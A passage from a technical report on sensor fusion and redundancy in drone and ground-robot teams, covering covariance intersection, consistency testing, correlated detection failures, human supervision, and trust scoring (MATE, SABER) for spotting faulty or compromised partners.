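$$\frac{1}{P} = \frac{\omega}{S_1 + \omega I_1} + \frac{1-\omega}{S_2 + (1-\omega)I_2}$$

For two equal estimates with $\omega = 0.5$, this gives $P = S + I/2$, so merging halves the independent part, $I$, and leaves the shared part, $S$, unchanged.

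Another approach is to keep a record of where each piece of data came from, its *provenance*. If both vehicles started from the same estimate, with variance $P_0$, the software can subtract the information that it would otherwise count twice:

$$\frac{1}{P} = \frac{1}{P_1} + \frac{1}{P_2} - \frac{1}{P_0}$$

The table compares the rules in one case. Both vehicles start with the same estimate of a landmark's position, which has a variance of 1 m², and each adds one measurement of its own with the same variance. Each vehicle's estimate then has a variance of 0.5 m², half of which comes from the shared estimate.

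| Rule | Claimed variance (m²) | True variance (m²) |
|---|---|---|
| Treat as independent | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Covariance intersection | 0.50 | 0.375 |
| Split covariance intersection | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Subtract the shared estimate | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The last two rules do best because they have more information, but they can become overconfident if that information is wrong. Chang, Chen and Mehta (2021), in *Resilient and Consistent Multirobot Cooperative Localization with Covariance Intersection*, object that robots which locate each other cannot clearly split their errors into independent and dependent parts. For example, a measurement that only the drone had a minute ago may since have reached the ground robot and come back to the drone in the map.

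Cros and colleagues extended the method to handle errors with a known correlation, such as those caused by the unpredictable movements of an object that both vehicles track. They prove that their version gives the smallest guaranteed bound for two estimates. *Overlapping Covariance Intersection* (Pedroso, Batista and Heemels, 2026) extends the method so that each vehicle keeps an upper bound on the joint errors of itself and its neighbours, and combines the bounds that several vehicles send.

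Chang and colleagues also review methods that track where information came from. In one, each underwater vehicle in a team kept a bank of estimates and merged only those with no data in common, but such a bank grows exponentially with the number of robots. Another method replaces old estimates instead of merging them, which discards their history. A third uses a tree of dependencies but detects only the most obvious repeats. Tracking every covariance exactly can require all the robots to communicate after each observation, and if one message is lost, the covariances are no longer guaranteed to be exact. Chang and colleagues' own method uses covariance intersection only when robots exchange estimates, so robots that miss a message lose some information but do not become overconfident.

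Two vehicles can keep such records more easily than a large team. The example drone could label each part of the terrain map with the source of the position it used. The ground robot could then use the whole map to avoid drops, but locate itself using only the parts that don't depend on its own position.

### Testing claimed uncertainty against real error

An assessor can check a team's claims from its logs with the *normalised estimation error squared* (NEES). For an error $e$ and a claimed covariance matrix $P$, it is

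$$\varepsilon = e^{\mathsf T} P^{-1} e$$

If the claimed uncertainty is correct, the average of $\varepsilon$ equals the number of quantities in $e$, which is 2 for a horizontal position and 3 for a position with a heading. A higher average means the claimed uncertainty is too small, and a lower one means it is too large. For the robot that received its own estimate back five times, the average would be 32 instead of 1.

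The test needs the true position, from a source much more accurate than the claim, such as motion capture or surveyed markers. Suppose a robot claims a standard deviation of 0.5 m along each of two axes, and its real errors are 0.6 m and 0.8 m:

$$\varepsilon = \frac{0.6^2 + 0.8^2}{0.5^2} = 4$$

This is twice the expected value, but a single result this high is weak evidence that the claimed errors are too small. If the claims are accurate and the errors are normally distributed, 95% of single results fall between 0.05 and 7.38. For an average over ten independent runs, the range narrows to 0.96–3.42. An average of 4 would fail the test and suggest that real errors are about $\sqrt{4/2} = 1.4$ times as large as claimed.

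The runs must be independent. Successive readings from one drive share most of their error, so a thousand of them provide less information than a thousand independent samples. Testing each kind of quantity separately also helps, because overestimating the uncertainty in one can hide underestimated uncertainty in another. *Swarming Without an Anchor (SWA)* (2025) describes using the averaged test to tune a drone's estimator in simulation, with separate checks on position and velocity.

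A high NEES shows that the claimed variance is too low, but not why. To check for double counting, the assessor can repeat the runs with sharing switched off. A simpler bench test is to park both vehicles, block all new measurements and let the vehicles exchange estimates for a few minutes. No new information is coming in, so if the claimed variance falls, the software is counting something twice.

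### What robot experiments have found

*Robust Cooperative Localization in Featureless Environments* (Khosravi, Ventura and Basiri, 2026) compares five ways for robots to locate each other. It simulates two ground robots, only one of which has a laser scanner. The other has to rely on its partner's observations and its own wheel sensors, much as a drone in a tunnel relies on a ground robot. The study runs each method five times with software that rejects false detections (outliers) and five times with a simpler detector that lets some through.

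The centralised method estimates both positions on one computer and tracks the covariance between them. The decentralised method also tracks it, but uses only every third measurement. The sequential and standard methods ignore the covariance, although the sequential one allows for the other robot's uncertainty. The fifth method is covariance intersection.

| Method | Position error, outliers rejected (m) | NEES | Position error, simpler detector (m) | NEES |
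|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 0.140 | 13.97 | 0.160 | 36.10 |
| Standard | 0.148 | 15.39 | 0.174 | 41.83 |
| Covariance intersection | 0.183 | 1.99 | 0.265 | 5.17 |
| Centralised | 0.220 | 0.70 | 0.335 | 1.14 |
| Decentralised | 0.223 | 0.69 | 0.282 | 0.89 |

The expected NEES is 3. The two methods with the smallest position errors underestimated their errors by far the most. With outliers rejected, their real errors were more than twice as large as estimated, and with the simpler detector they were about three and a half times as large. An assessor who looked only at accuracy would have chosen one of these methods. Five runs are too few to rank the methods' accuracy with confidence, but the gap in NEES is large.

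Khosravi and colleagues recommend covariance intersection for safety-critical work because it guarantees consistency. However, the guarantee holds only if the inputs' uncertainties aren't understated, as they are in a false detection. With the simpler detector, covariance intersection's average NEES rose to 5.17. If the five runs count as independent samples, accurate uncertainty estimates would usually give an average between 1.25 and 5.50, so this result is only just within the range.

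They also report a test that needs no ground truth, the *normalised innovation squared*, which compares each measurement with the estimator's prediction. Its expected value here is 2. With outliers rejected, it was 3.31 for the overconfident sequential method and 3.59 for the overcautious centralised one, so it would not have distinguished the two methods. One likely reason is that the robots measured only their positions relative to each other, and an error that shifts both robots equally doesn't change those measurements. A team that passes this test in the field may still be counting the same information twice.

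In *Decentralized and Fully Onboard*, Goudar and Schoellig (2026) flew three drones in formation under trees and inside a metal dome, and report errors on the order of 10 cm. Each drone measures its distance to its neighbours and takes their latest position estimates as given, but assumes a larger measurement error when a neighbour's estimate is uncertain. This resembles the sequential method, which was accurate but overconfident in Khosravi and colleagues' simulation. The published formula also adds a variance, in square metres, to a standard deviation, in metres. A neighbour with a position variance of 0.04 m², or a standard deviation of 0.2 m, therefore adds only 0.04 m to the assumed error.

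Correlations between one vehicle's successive estimates also matter. Suppose a drone's position estimate has a variance of 1 m² and drift adds 0.01 m² in the next second. Both position estimates share the earlier error, so the distance travelled between them has a variance of only 0.01 m². Treating the two errors as independent would give 2.01 m², and the team would give a good measurement of movement almost no weight. Pritzl, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Degradation-Aware Cooperative Multi-Modal GNSS-Denied Localization Leveraging LiDAR-Based Robot Detections*, avoid this by weighting each movement according to how much the drone's reported uncertainty changed. In trials with a real ground robot and drones, their system improved the accuracy of the vehicles' position estimates when some sensors were performing badly.

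Covariance intersection also reduces memory and radio use, because vehicles needn't store or send the covariances between their estimates. *D-GVIO* (Luo, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses it for that reason. Its vehicles find partners viewing the same landmarks by broadcasting a 2 kB summary of the scene ten times a second, whereas a full message takes about 191 kB.

### Biased inputs stay biased

None of these rules removes a constant error. If a misaligned compass shifts every reported landmark to one side, merging ten such reports leaves the shift in place.

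In *Decentralized Multi-Robot Obstacle Detection and Tracking in a Maritime Scenario*, Ahmed and Frémont (2026) simulated three drones and a surface vessel that locate floating containers and merge their estimates by covariance intersection. The drones' median detection errors were 2.2 to 4.7 m, depending on the container, but the middle half of the errors typically spanned only 0.2 to 0.4 m. This suggests a constant offset rather than random scatter.

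After merging, the root-mean-square error was 4.1 m. If the reported uncertainty is similar in every direction, its average corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.4 m along each axis, or 0.7 m in three dimensions. The actual error was therefore about six times the reported uncertainty, although Ahmed and Frémont describe their covariances as conservative. The software stops observing a container once the reported uncertainty in its position is low enough, so a drone could leave while the container's position on the map is still wrong by metres.

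NEES would reveal such a mismatch. To find its cause, the assessor should also average the signed errors, because random errors tend to cancel while a constant offset remains.

The guarantee also depends on the mathematics being linear, but converting a range and a heading into a position is nonlinear. The nonlinearity hardly matters for small angles, but for large ones, Noack and colleagues point out that the dependence between two estimates can take forms that a covariance doesn't describe, and that researchers haven't settled what a conservative result would be in that case.

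### Uncertainty in learned fusion

Covariance intersection needs a covariance from each vehicle, but the features that vehicles exchange in intermediate fusion don't come with one. The network learns from examples how much weight to give each vehicle, and its training doesn't guarantee that it will discount a repeated observation.

Several groups have added estimates of uncertainty to such networks. *UECP* (2026) describes a separate part of the network that learns from raw sensor data to predict where each vehicle's sensing is reliable. The fusion software uses the resulting map to weight the vehicles' features. *Uncertainty-Driven Efficient Communication for UAV-Based Collaborative Perception* (2026) distinguishes places that a drone cannot observe well from places where its detector is unsure. In the second case, the method estimates how unsure the detector is about whether an object is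 there and about the object's position and size. These estimates help determine which data are worth sending.

Such maps can improve detection without being *calibrated*. A detector is calibrated if, for example, 90% of the detections it makes with 90% confidence are real. A map that correctly ranks places by reliability is useful as a weight even if all its numbers are too high, but a planner that treats those numbers as probabilities will take too much risk.

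*UNCAP* (2025) takes up calibration directly. Its vehicles calibrate their confidence in each object before merging the scores of objects that two of them detect. However, two calibrated scores don't always produce a calibrated result. Suppose the drone and the ground robot each report a drop with 90% confidence, and that a drop was as likely as not beforehand. If their errors are independent, the combined probability is

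$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.9}{0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1} \approx 98.8\%$$

If the robots always make the same mistakes, perhaps because they use the same detector, the probability is still 90%. Treating their reports as independent would again count the same information twice, this time with probabilities instead of variances.

An assessor can test for double counting by grouping the team's merged detections by stated confidence and counting how many are real, counting objects that both vehicles reported separately. Out of 100 detections reported by both vehicles, about one should be false if the correct confidence is 98.8%, compared with ten if it is 90%, so even a small field test is usually enough to distinguish the two.

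## Estimating how often both vehicles are wrong together

The example ground robot's own sensors detect a drop from 1 m away, which is too late for it to stop at 1.5 m/s. At 1 m/s it needs 0.5 m to react and 0.25 m to brake, so it can stop in time. Suppose its sensors miss 10% of drops. The drone misses 5%, so if the misses are independent, both miss a given drop with probability $0.05 \times 0.10$, or 0.5%. The chance of at least one joint miss among 20 drops is then $1 - 0.995^{20}$, or about 10%, compared with 64% when the robot relied on the drone alone.

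That improvement depends on the ground robot detecting the hazard with its own sensors, early enough to stop. If it relies on the drone's data, the team counts the same information twice. The robot must also detect the drops that the drone misses, and a robot that detects 90% of all drops may detect a much smaller share of those.

How well a second vehicle checks the first can depend on the hazard. In field demonstrations by Cladera and colleagues, the drone's map marked some buildings as roads, and the ground robot often detected the error and corrected its path. It could not correct for kerbs because its sensors did not detect them.

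If an assessor knows only the two average miss rates, the joint miss rate could be anywhere from zero to 5%, the lower of the two averages.

### Why the average miss rates are not enough

Let $d(x)$ be the chance that the drone misses drop $x$, and $g(x)$ the chance that the ground robot misses it. Here $x$ covers everything about the drop that affects detection, such as its size, the light and any leaves over it. The model assumes that once $x$ is fixed, the two misses are independent, so both vehicles miss the drop with probability $d(x)\,g(x)$. The average over all the drops on the site is

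$$P(\text{both miss}) = \mathbb{E}[d\,g] = \mathbb{E}[d]\,\mathbb{E}[g] + \text{Cov}(d,g)$$

The last step uses the definition of covariance. The first term is the rate at which both vehicles would be wrong together if their errors were independent, and the second measures whether drops that are hard for one vehicle are also hard for the other.

The idea comes from research on software. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, considered programs that different people write separately to the same specification. They defined the difficulty of an input as the proportion of programmers whose programs would fail on it. Both programs come from the same population of programmers, so $d$ and $g$ are the same function and the covariance becomes a variance:

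$$P(\text{both fail}) = \mathbb{E}[d]^2 + \text{Var}(d)$$

A variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally difficult. In practice inputs differ in difficulty, so separately written programs should fail together more often than independence predicts.

*The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) applies the same reasoning to hardware, using two emergency cooling pumps as an example. If one pump fails to start, conditions are probably bad for pumps of that type, so the other is more likely to fail too. In the worst case, every pump fails in the same 10% of conditions and works in the rest, so a second pump adds nothing.

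In the example team, suppose a tenth of the drops are hard to detect, perhaps because leaves cover them.

| Drops | Share | Drone misses | Ground robot misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 10% | 41% | 82% | 33.6% |
| Easy | 90% | 1% | 2% | 0.02% |
| All | 100% | 5% | 10% | 3.4% |

On average, the drone still misses 5% of drops and the ground robot 10%, but the ground robot misses 68% of the drops that the drone misses. Both therefore miss the same drop nearly seven times as often as they would if their errors were independent. Over 20 drops, the chance of at least one joint miss rises from about 10% to about 50%.

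The covariance can also be negative. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the model to programs that teams write by different methods, since those programs may be prone to fail on different inputs. In theory, such programs can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

For the robots, the different methods are different viewpoints and sensors. Suppose overhanging branches hide a tenth of the drops from above, so the drone misses 41% of these and the ground robot 2%. Another tenth lie behind low banks, where the drone misses 1% and the ground robot 82%. The rest are easy for both vehicles. The average miss rates are again 5% for the drone and 10% for the ground robot, but the joint miss rate is only 0.18%, and the chance of at least one joint miss over 20 drops is 3.5%.

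The joint rate also depends on the site. If 30% of drops were covered by leaves instead of 10%, both vehicles would miss about 10% of all drops. An assessor therefore needs to know how common the hard cases are where the team will work.

### What experiments have found

Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) is the best-known test of independence. They asked 27 students at two universities to each write a program from the same specification, without discussing it with each other. The program had to decide whether radar echoes justified launching an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random test cases.

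Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the test cases. Based on their individual failure rates, about 126 such cases would be expected if the programs failed independently. In two cases, eight programs failed.

About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, so rounding caused wrong answers in borderline cases. Others forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180°. The students had not copied these mistakes from each other, and the shared faults that Knight and Leveson first analysed each appeared in programs from both universities.

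The programs were short, and Knight and Leveson warn that the result may not extend to other applications. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* responds to objections from supporters of the technique. Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. Two or more programs failed together on 429 test cases, compared with about 115 expected.

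When Ron and colleagues combined the programs in threes and took a majority vote, the average still fell from 387 to 131 failures per million cases. If the failures had been independent, the average would have been below one.

The most direct evidence on sensing comes from Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*. They ran a camera-based detector and a lidar-based one on the same recorded traffic scenes and noted which of 187,544 objects each detector found. The miss rates below follow from their counts.

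| Distance | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both, if independent | Both, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 2.9% | 5.2% |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 13.2% | 19.7% |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 26.6% | 35.2% |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 47.9% | 58.3% |
| All | 53.6% | 39.8% | 21.3% | 31.2% |

Distance makes objects harder for both sensors to detect, but it doesn't explain all of the overlap in their misses. Within every distance band, the measured figure for joint misses is higher than the figure calculated by assuming independence. Grouping drops into "hard" and "easy" could also leave some of the overlap unexplained. If difficulty varies within each group, the calculation for the example team will probably underestimate the joint misses.

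Both sensors were on the same vehicle, so anything hidden from one was usually hidden from the other. A drone looking from above should see some of what was hidden from both.

*Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) compared changing the viewpoint with changing the detector in simulated driving. One detector using two cameras 0.3 m apart made errors in both views on about 15% of objects, counting false detections as well as misses. Two different detectors using the same image were both wrong on about 10%. If errors were independent, the figure calculated from the published results would be less than 4% in either case. The best of 21 pairs of detectors shared errors on 7% of objects, and pairs with similar designs shared more.

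Results from a 0.3 m shift in viewpoint are weak evidence about a drone tens of metres up. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, tested a larger change of view on a much simpler task, training each network to recognise three-dimensional digits from a different flat projection. This reduced the correlation between the networks' errors more than separate training did, but the errors were still not independent. With ordinary images, the correlation was close to 0.60 even between networks with different designs and training data. Special training could reduce the correlation to zero, but it made the individual networks less accurate.

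A correlation $\rho$ between two vehicles' misses, with average miss rates $a$ and $b$, gives

$$P(\text{both miss}) = ab + \rho\sqrt{a(1-a)\,b(1-b)}$$

With individual miss rates of 5% and 10%, a correlation of 0.60 would give a joint miss rate of 4.4%. The correlation in the example with leaf-covered drops is 0.44, so that example isn't an extreme case.

More accurate models may not help as much as their individual scores suggest. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two language models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one set of tests, and that more accurate models agreed more often. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found a similar trend. These results are only indirect evidence about object detectors, but they apply more closely to a team that uses one language model to plan a route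 and another to check it.

None of these experiments paired a drone with a ground robot, so a team has to measure its own joint misses. It can do this by showing both vehicles the same drops and counting how many both missed, how many only one missed and how many neither missed. Joint misses are rarer than single ones, so estimating their rate takes more trials than measuring either vehicle alone.

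### Common causes in an air-ground team

An assessor can find the conditions in which both vehicles are likely to fail by listing what the vehicles have in common. The table gives the main things they may share on a hazardous site.

| Common cause | Effect on the drone | Effect on the ground robot | What may still work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dust | Hides the ground from the camera | Scatters the laser and blocks the camera | Radar |
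| Smoke | Hides the ground from above | Blocks cameras and lasers | Radar or thermal cameras |
| Low light | Camera loses detail | Camera loses detail | Laser scanners |
| Loss of satellite positioning | Puts detections in the wrong place | Loses its place on the map | Surveyed markers |
| Radiation damage | Degrades the camera and computer | Does the same, often sooner because the robot is closer to the source | A replacement kept away from the source |
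| Shared training data | Doesn't recognise an unfamiliar hazard | Doesn't recognise it either | A sensor that measures the ground's height |
| Shared software | A bug freezes or delays the images | The same bug does the same | A separate program that stops the robot |
| One radio link | Cannot send reports | Receives neither reports nor a remote stop command | A rule to stop when messages cease |

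One vehicle can also cause the other's failure. A low-flying drone's rotors can raise dust that blinds the ground robot, and test flights over a clean floor would not reveal this.

Even a rare common cause can account for most joint misses. If dust hides 2% of drops from both vehicles, it adds about two percentage points to the joint miss rate, four times the 0.5% expected if the vehicles' misses were independent.

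Adding different sensors helps with some of these causes but not others. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives the example of direct sunlight blinding a camera while a radar keeps measuring distances. However, software faults can corrupt or delay data from several sensors before the system combines it. *Air-Ground Collaborative Robots for Fire and Rescue Missions* (2024) notes that many methods assume stable surroundings, reliable sensing and good communications, all of which a fire may remove at the same time.

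Shared training can be harder to spot than shared hardware. *General Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) warns that robots with identical perception models and similar viewpoints can all miss the same hidden object. Two detectors with different names may also share a general-purpose base model. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) found that the performance of models adapted from the same base tended to rise and fall together across tasks. The assessor should therefore ask where each detector's training data and base model came from.

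### The beta-factor method

Engineers often account for common causes with a single number, the *beta factor* ($\beta$). It is the probability that, when one channel of a redundant system fails, a common cause has made the others fail too. If each of two channels fails with probability $p$, common causes make both fail with probability $\beta p$, and independent failures that happen to coincide add a little more.

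Littlewood cites a 1981 hardware report that claimed to have data for beta factors between 0.07 and 0.4. The report considered a system that works as long as two of its three components do. To keep the system's failure probability below 1 in 1,000, each component could fail up to 1.8% of the time if failures were independent, but only about 0.5% of the time with realistic common causes.

For the example team, an assessor can apply the beta factor to the drone's miss rate, the lower of the two. Values from 0.07 to 0.4 give joint miss rates of about 0.8% to 2.2%. The example with leaf-covered drops needs a beta factor of about 0.65, so an assessor who borrowed a value from hardware would underestimate the risk.

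Littlewood identifies a more basic weakness in the method, which is its assumption that common failures remain a fixed proportion of all failures. Suppose engineers improve the drone until it never misses an easy drop, which cuts its miss rate from 5% to 4.1%. Joint misses hardly change, falling from 3.38% to 3.36%, because nearly all of them involve hard drops. A constant beta factor would predict that they fall by about 18%, in proportion to the drone's miss rate.

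The method is still useful for a rough early estimate, especially for hardware faults. But a team that improves its detectors needs to measure joint misses again instead of reusing the old beta factor.

### Whether a human supervisor is another check

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that no "higher authority" could step in after a failure. Many robot teams do have a human supervisor, but multiplying the joint miss rate by the supervisor's own miss rate for drops can be misleading.

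If the supervisor sees only the combined map, their chance of missing a drop that both vehicles missed is close to 100%, because the map shows ordinary ground there. The chance is lower if they know about the drop from another source, such as a site plan.

Showing the supervisor the drone's photographs is better, because a person may recognise a hole that the software missed. But leaves that hide a hole from the software will probably hide it from the person too. A live view from the ground robot shows the area from a different angle. The supervisor also needs enough time to stop the robot.

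*Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Andersson and Othman, 2026), a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, studied how people respond when two views disagree. Thirty-three participants watched simulated video from a ground vehicle and from a drone flying about 10 seconds ahead. When the vehicle stopped and asked for help, participants chose whether to take control or let it continue. They took control in 31.8% of cases when the views conflicted and in 7.6% when the views agreed.

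The participants could respond to the conflict because they saw the two views separately. Software that merges the views into one map may resolve the conflict before anyone sees it. But Andersson and Othman didn't test a combined map, so their evidence on this point is indirect.

The experiment also doesn't show how well people catch missed hazards, because in every conflict the drone's view showed an obstacle that was no longer there, and the analysis left out the trials with a real obstacle. Several participants were unsure how old the drone's picture was, and two thought the drone was following the vehicle. A supervisor with those misunderstandings could dismiss a correct warning as out of date.

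An assessor can measure the supervisor's contribution directly by removing some known drops from the map in a simulated mission, leaving the supervisor's other information unchanged, and counting how many times the supervisor stops the robot in time. If the supervisor stops it for half of these drops, and they are as hard to see as the ones both vehicles really miss, the example team's rate of unnoticed drops falls from 3.4% to 1.7%.

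## Detecting a partner that is wrong or compromised

A joint miss rate is an average over many missions, but during a mission the ground robot needs to determine whether the drone's reports are reliable now. The drone may be faulty, perhaps because dust has coated its lens, or it may be *compromised*, meaning an attacker controls what it sends. Digital signatures confirm which vehicle sent a message, but a faulty or compromised drone can still sign its messages correctly, so the ground robot has to check their contents.

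### Four checks on a report

The simplest check is whether a report is physically plausible. A drop in the ground can't move, so one that shifts 3 m between two messages points to an error in detection or positioning. This check needs no second observer, but it catches only impossible reports. It won't catch a drop that the drone missed, because a blank patch on the map is plausible.

The ground robot can also compare the two vehicles' reports where they cover the same part of their *fields of view*, the areas their sensors can observe. If only one vehicle reports an object that both should have detected, one of them is wrong.

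Repeated observations help separate lasting errors from ordinary ones. *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined the mistakes of honest vehicles in simulated traffic. Most of the objects they missed or falsely reported were over 50 m away, and most errors were brief, so a lasting error about a nearby object is more suspicious. A lasting error is a weaker clue for a drone over leaf-covered ground, because an honest drone can miss the same hole in every photograph.

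The ground robot makes the last check when it arrives and observes the place itself. This evidence is direct but one-sided, because the robot steers around the drops that the drone reports and so rarely detects a false report. It does drive over ground that the drone reported as clear, but unless it drives slowly, it detects a missed drop too late to stop.

### The Multi-Agent Trust Estimator

*Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE* (Hallyburton and Pajic, 2025) turns the comparisons between vehicles into trust scores. Its Multi-Agent Trust Estimator (MATE) scores each vehicle and each *track*, the software's running record of an object. A vehicle's score, called agent trust, reflects how well its reports agree with those of trusted vehicles. A track's score, called track trust, reflects how likely it is that the object exists and that its estimated position and motion are right.

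MATE stores each score as a Beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Roughly, $\alpha$ is the amount of evidence in favour and $\beta$ is the amount against. The score is the mean, $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. A new track might start at $\alpha=\beta=1$, which gives a score of 0.5.

Each round begins by letting old evidence fade. One of the published rules moves both parameters a fraction $\omega$ of the way back to their starting values:

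$$\alpha_t = (1-\omega)\,\alpha_{t-1} + \omega\,\alpha_0$$

The software then works out what each vehicle should have observed. For a laser scanner, it takes the furthest return in each direction as the limit of the view. An object behind a parked lorry lies beyond that limit, so a vehicle loses no trust for failing to report it.

Next, the software matches each vehicle's reports to the tracks. Every match or mismatch produces a piece of evidence with a value $v$ and a confidence $c$.

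| Situation | Evidence about the track | Evidence about the vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle reports the object | $v = 1$ | $v$ = track trust |
| Object is in view but the vehicle doesn't report it | $v = 0$ | $v$ = 1 − track trust |
| Object is out of view | None | None |

For evidence about a track, $c$ is the vehicle's trust score. For evidence about a vehicle, $c$ is 1 minus the variance of the track's trust. The software adds the evidence to the two parameters:

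$$\alpha \leftarrow \alpha + \sum c\,v, \qquad \beta \leftarrow \beta + \sum w\,c\,(1-v)$$

The weight $w$ is 1 for most evidence and higher for clearly negative evidence, so vehicles lose trust faster than they gain it. The software first updates the track scores using the vehicles' previous scores, then updates the vehicle scores using the new track scores.

Finally, the scores affect fusion. MATE flags tracks with low trust but keeps them in memory because they still provide evidence about the vehicles. When a vehicle's measurement corrects an object's estimated position, MATE multiplies the correction by the vehicle's trust score raised to an adjustable power. With a score of 0.8 and a power of 1, a 1 m correction becomes 0.8 m.

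Suppose the example drone has $\alpha=8$ and $\beta=2$, a trust of 0.80, and the ground robot has $\alpha=9$ and $\beta=1$, a trust of 0.90. The drone reports a new drop. According to the software, the place is in the ground robot's view, but the robot reports nothing there. With $w=1$ and no fading, the track's trust becomes

$$\frac{1+0.8}{(1+0.8)+(1+0.9)} = \frac{1.8}{3.7} \approx 0.49$$

The variance of this trust is 0.053, so the confidence for the next step is 0.947. The drone's new score is

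$$\frac{8 + 0.947\times 0.486}{10 + 0.947} \approx 0.77$$

The same calculation lowers the ground robot's score to 0.87. Trust in both vehicles falls because the disagreement doesn't show which one is wrong. If evidence with a value below 0.5 counts three times as much against a track or vehicle, the drone's score falls to 0.68 and the ground robot's only to 0.88.

The calculation would be the same if the drop were real and the ground robot had missed it. That could easily happen, because the robot detects a drop from only 1 m away. Its laser may hit a wall far beyond the hole, and MATE's method would then treat the hole as visible. An air-ground team therefore needs a separate expected field of view for each kind of hazard.

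### Tests with street sensors and drones

Hallyburton and Pajic tested MATE on simulated street junctions with four observers. Their measure of tracking error combined position errors with a penalty for missing or extra objects. Using the trust scores removed 94% of the added error when one observer reported false objects, and 76% when two did.

In a third case, one observer hid two real objects. The combined map barely changed because the other observers could see the objects, but MATE quickly lowered that observer's score. These are only three cases, and Hallyburton and Pajic warn that false reports are harder to identify when several attackers coordinate them.

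*Trust-Based Assured Sensor Fusion in Distributed Aerial Autonomy* (Hallyburton and Pajic, 2025) applies the method to simulated drones with downward-facing cameras. Each drone keeps its own trust scores for the others and merges their position estimates by covariance intersection, weighted by trust. Two drones with trust scores of 0.8 and 0.4 would get weights of 2/3 and 1/3. A compromised drone could still break covariance intersection's guarantee by understating its own uncertainty.

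In a test with 25 drones, some began reporting false objects after 1.5 seconds. The share of tracked objects that were real fell, then recovered to about its earlier level. The trust scores became more accurate as the number of drones rose from 10 to 50. In one layout of ten drones, one drone's view overlapped with no other's, so there was no evidence about whether it could be trusted.

These simulations leave out message delays and losses, and assume that nothing blocks a drone's view of the ground. If branches hid objects from an uncompromised drone, the same software would lower the drone's score for failing to report them.

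### One false report among many true ones

MATE combines the evidence about a vehicle from every object it reports. Suppose the drone correctly reports 19 objects but repeatedly leaves out a twentieth, and each track has a trust of 0.95. In each round, 19 pieces of evidence have a value of 0.95 and one has a value of 0.05. With equal weights, the drone's score settles near the average of 0.905 however long the omission lasts, compared with 0.95 for a drone that leaves nothing out. Tripling the weight of the negative evidence lowers the score only to about 0.83.

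Liu and colleagues designed SABER (Selective Agent–object Bayesian Estimation of Reliability) to solve this problem. It keeps MATE's general score and adds a closer check on individual objects near at least one of the vehicles. For each pair of a vehicle and an object, the software keeps a running total $S$ of suspicious events, such as a failure to report an object in view:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + \ell_t)$$

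Here $\ell_t$ is $\ln(p_1/p_0)$ if a suspicious event occurs and $\ln\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}$ if not, where $p_0$ is the rate of such events with honest vehicles and $p_1$ is a higher rate the designer wants to detect. With $p_0 = 0.1$ and $p_1 = 0.5$, each event adds 1.61 and each normal observation subtracts 0.59. Three events in a row therefore raise the total by 4.8, while three normal observations are enough to cancel the effect of a single event.

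When the total for a vehicle and an object passes a limit, the software gives that pair its own trust score by comparing the vehicle's reports on the object with other vehicles' reports. The vehicle's overall trust can't exceed its lowest pair score. In the example with 20 objects, the 19 correct reports would no longer hide the omission.

The tests used simulated traffic with three to five vehicles and 688 attack cases. The table shows the results when an attacker hid or added one object. "False alarms" is the share of honest vehicles flagged at the end of the attack.

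| Attack | MATE: attackers detected | MATE: false alarms | SABER: attackers detected | SABER: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late fusion, object hidden | 97.2% | 14.5% | 90.3% | 3.5% |
| Late fusion, object added | 11.4% | 10.1% | 100% | 5.6% |
| Intermediate fusion, object hidden | 94.7% | 26.0% | 85.9% | 1.3% |
| Intermediate fusion, object added | 34.3% | 20.7% | 87.6% | 1.4% |

The intermediate-fusion rows show one of several attack methods. Against a less effective method, SABER detected 49% of attackers that hid an object and 56% of those that added one.

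MATE detected more of the attackers that hid an object, but also flagged far more honest vehicles. It was especially poor at detecting attackers that added a false object in late fusion, flagging them hardly more often than honest vehicles. Liu and colleagues explain that a new false object has no history to contradict it, and that the attacker's own reports raise trust in the object's track. Quadrupling MATE's penalty for negative evidence raised detection of these attackers to 36%, but also raised false alarms to 32%.

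SABER avoids this self-support, which is another form of double counting, by leaving a vehicle's own reports out of the evidence used to judge it. When Liu and colleagues put those reports back in without changing the limit for flagging a vehicle, detection in late fusion fell from 90% to 6% for hidden objects and from 100% to 0% for added ones.

When attacks are rare, most alarms can be false even if the false-alarm rate is low. Suppose an attacker controls the partner in 1% of missions, and the software makes one decision per mission with SABER's detection and false-alarm rates for hidden objects in late fusion. Only about one alarm in five would be correct. The response to an alarm therefore has to be safe even when no attacker controls the partner.

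SABER also needs time to build up evidence, so it may miss an attack that lasts only one or two video frames or keeps switching between objects.

### Using the vehicle's own view as the reference

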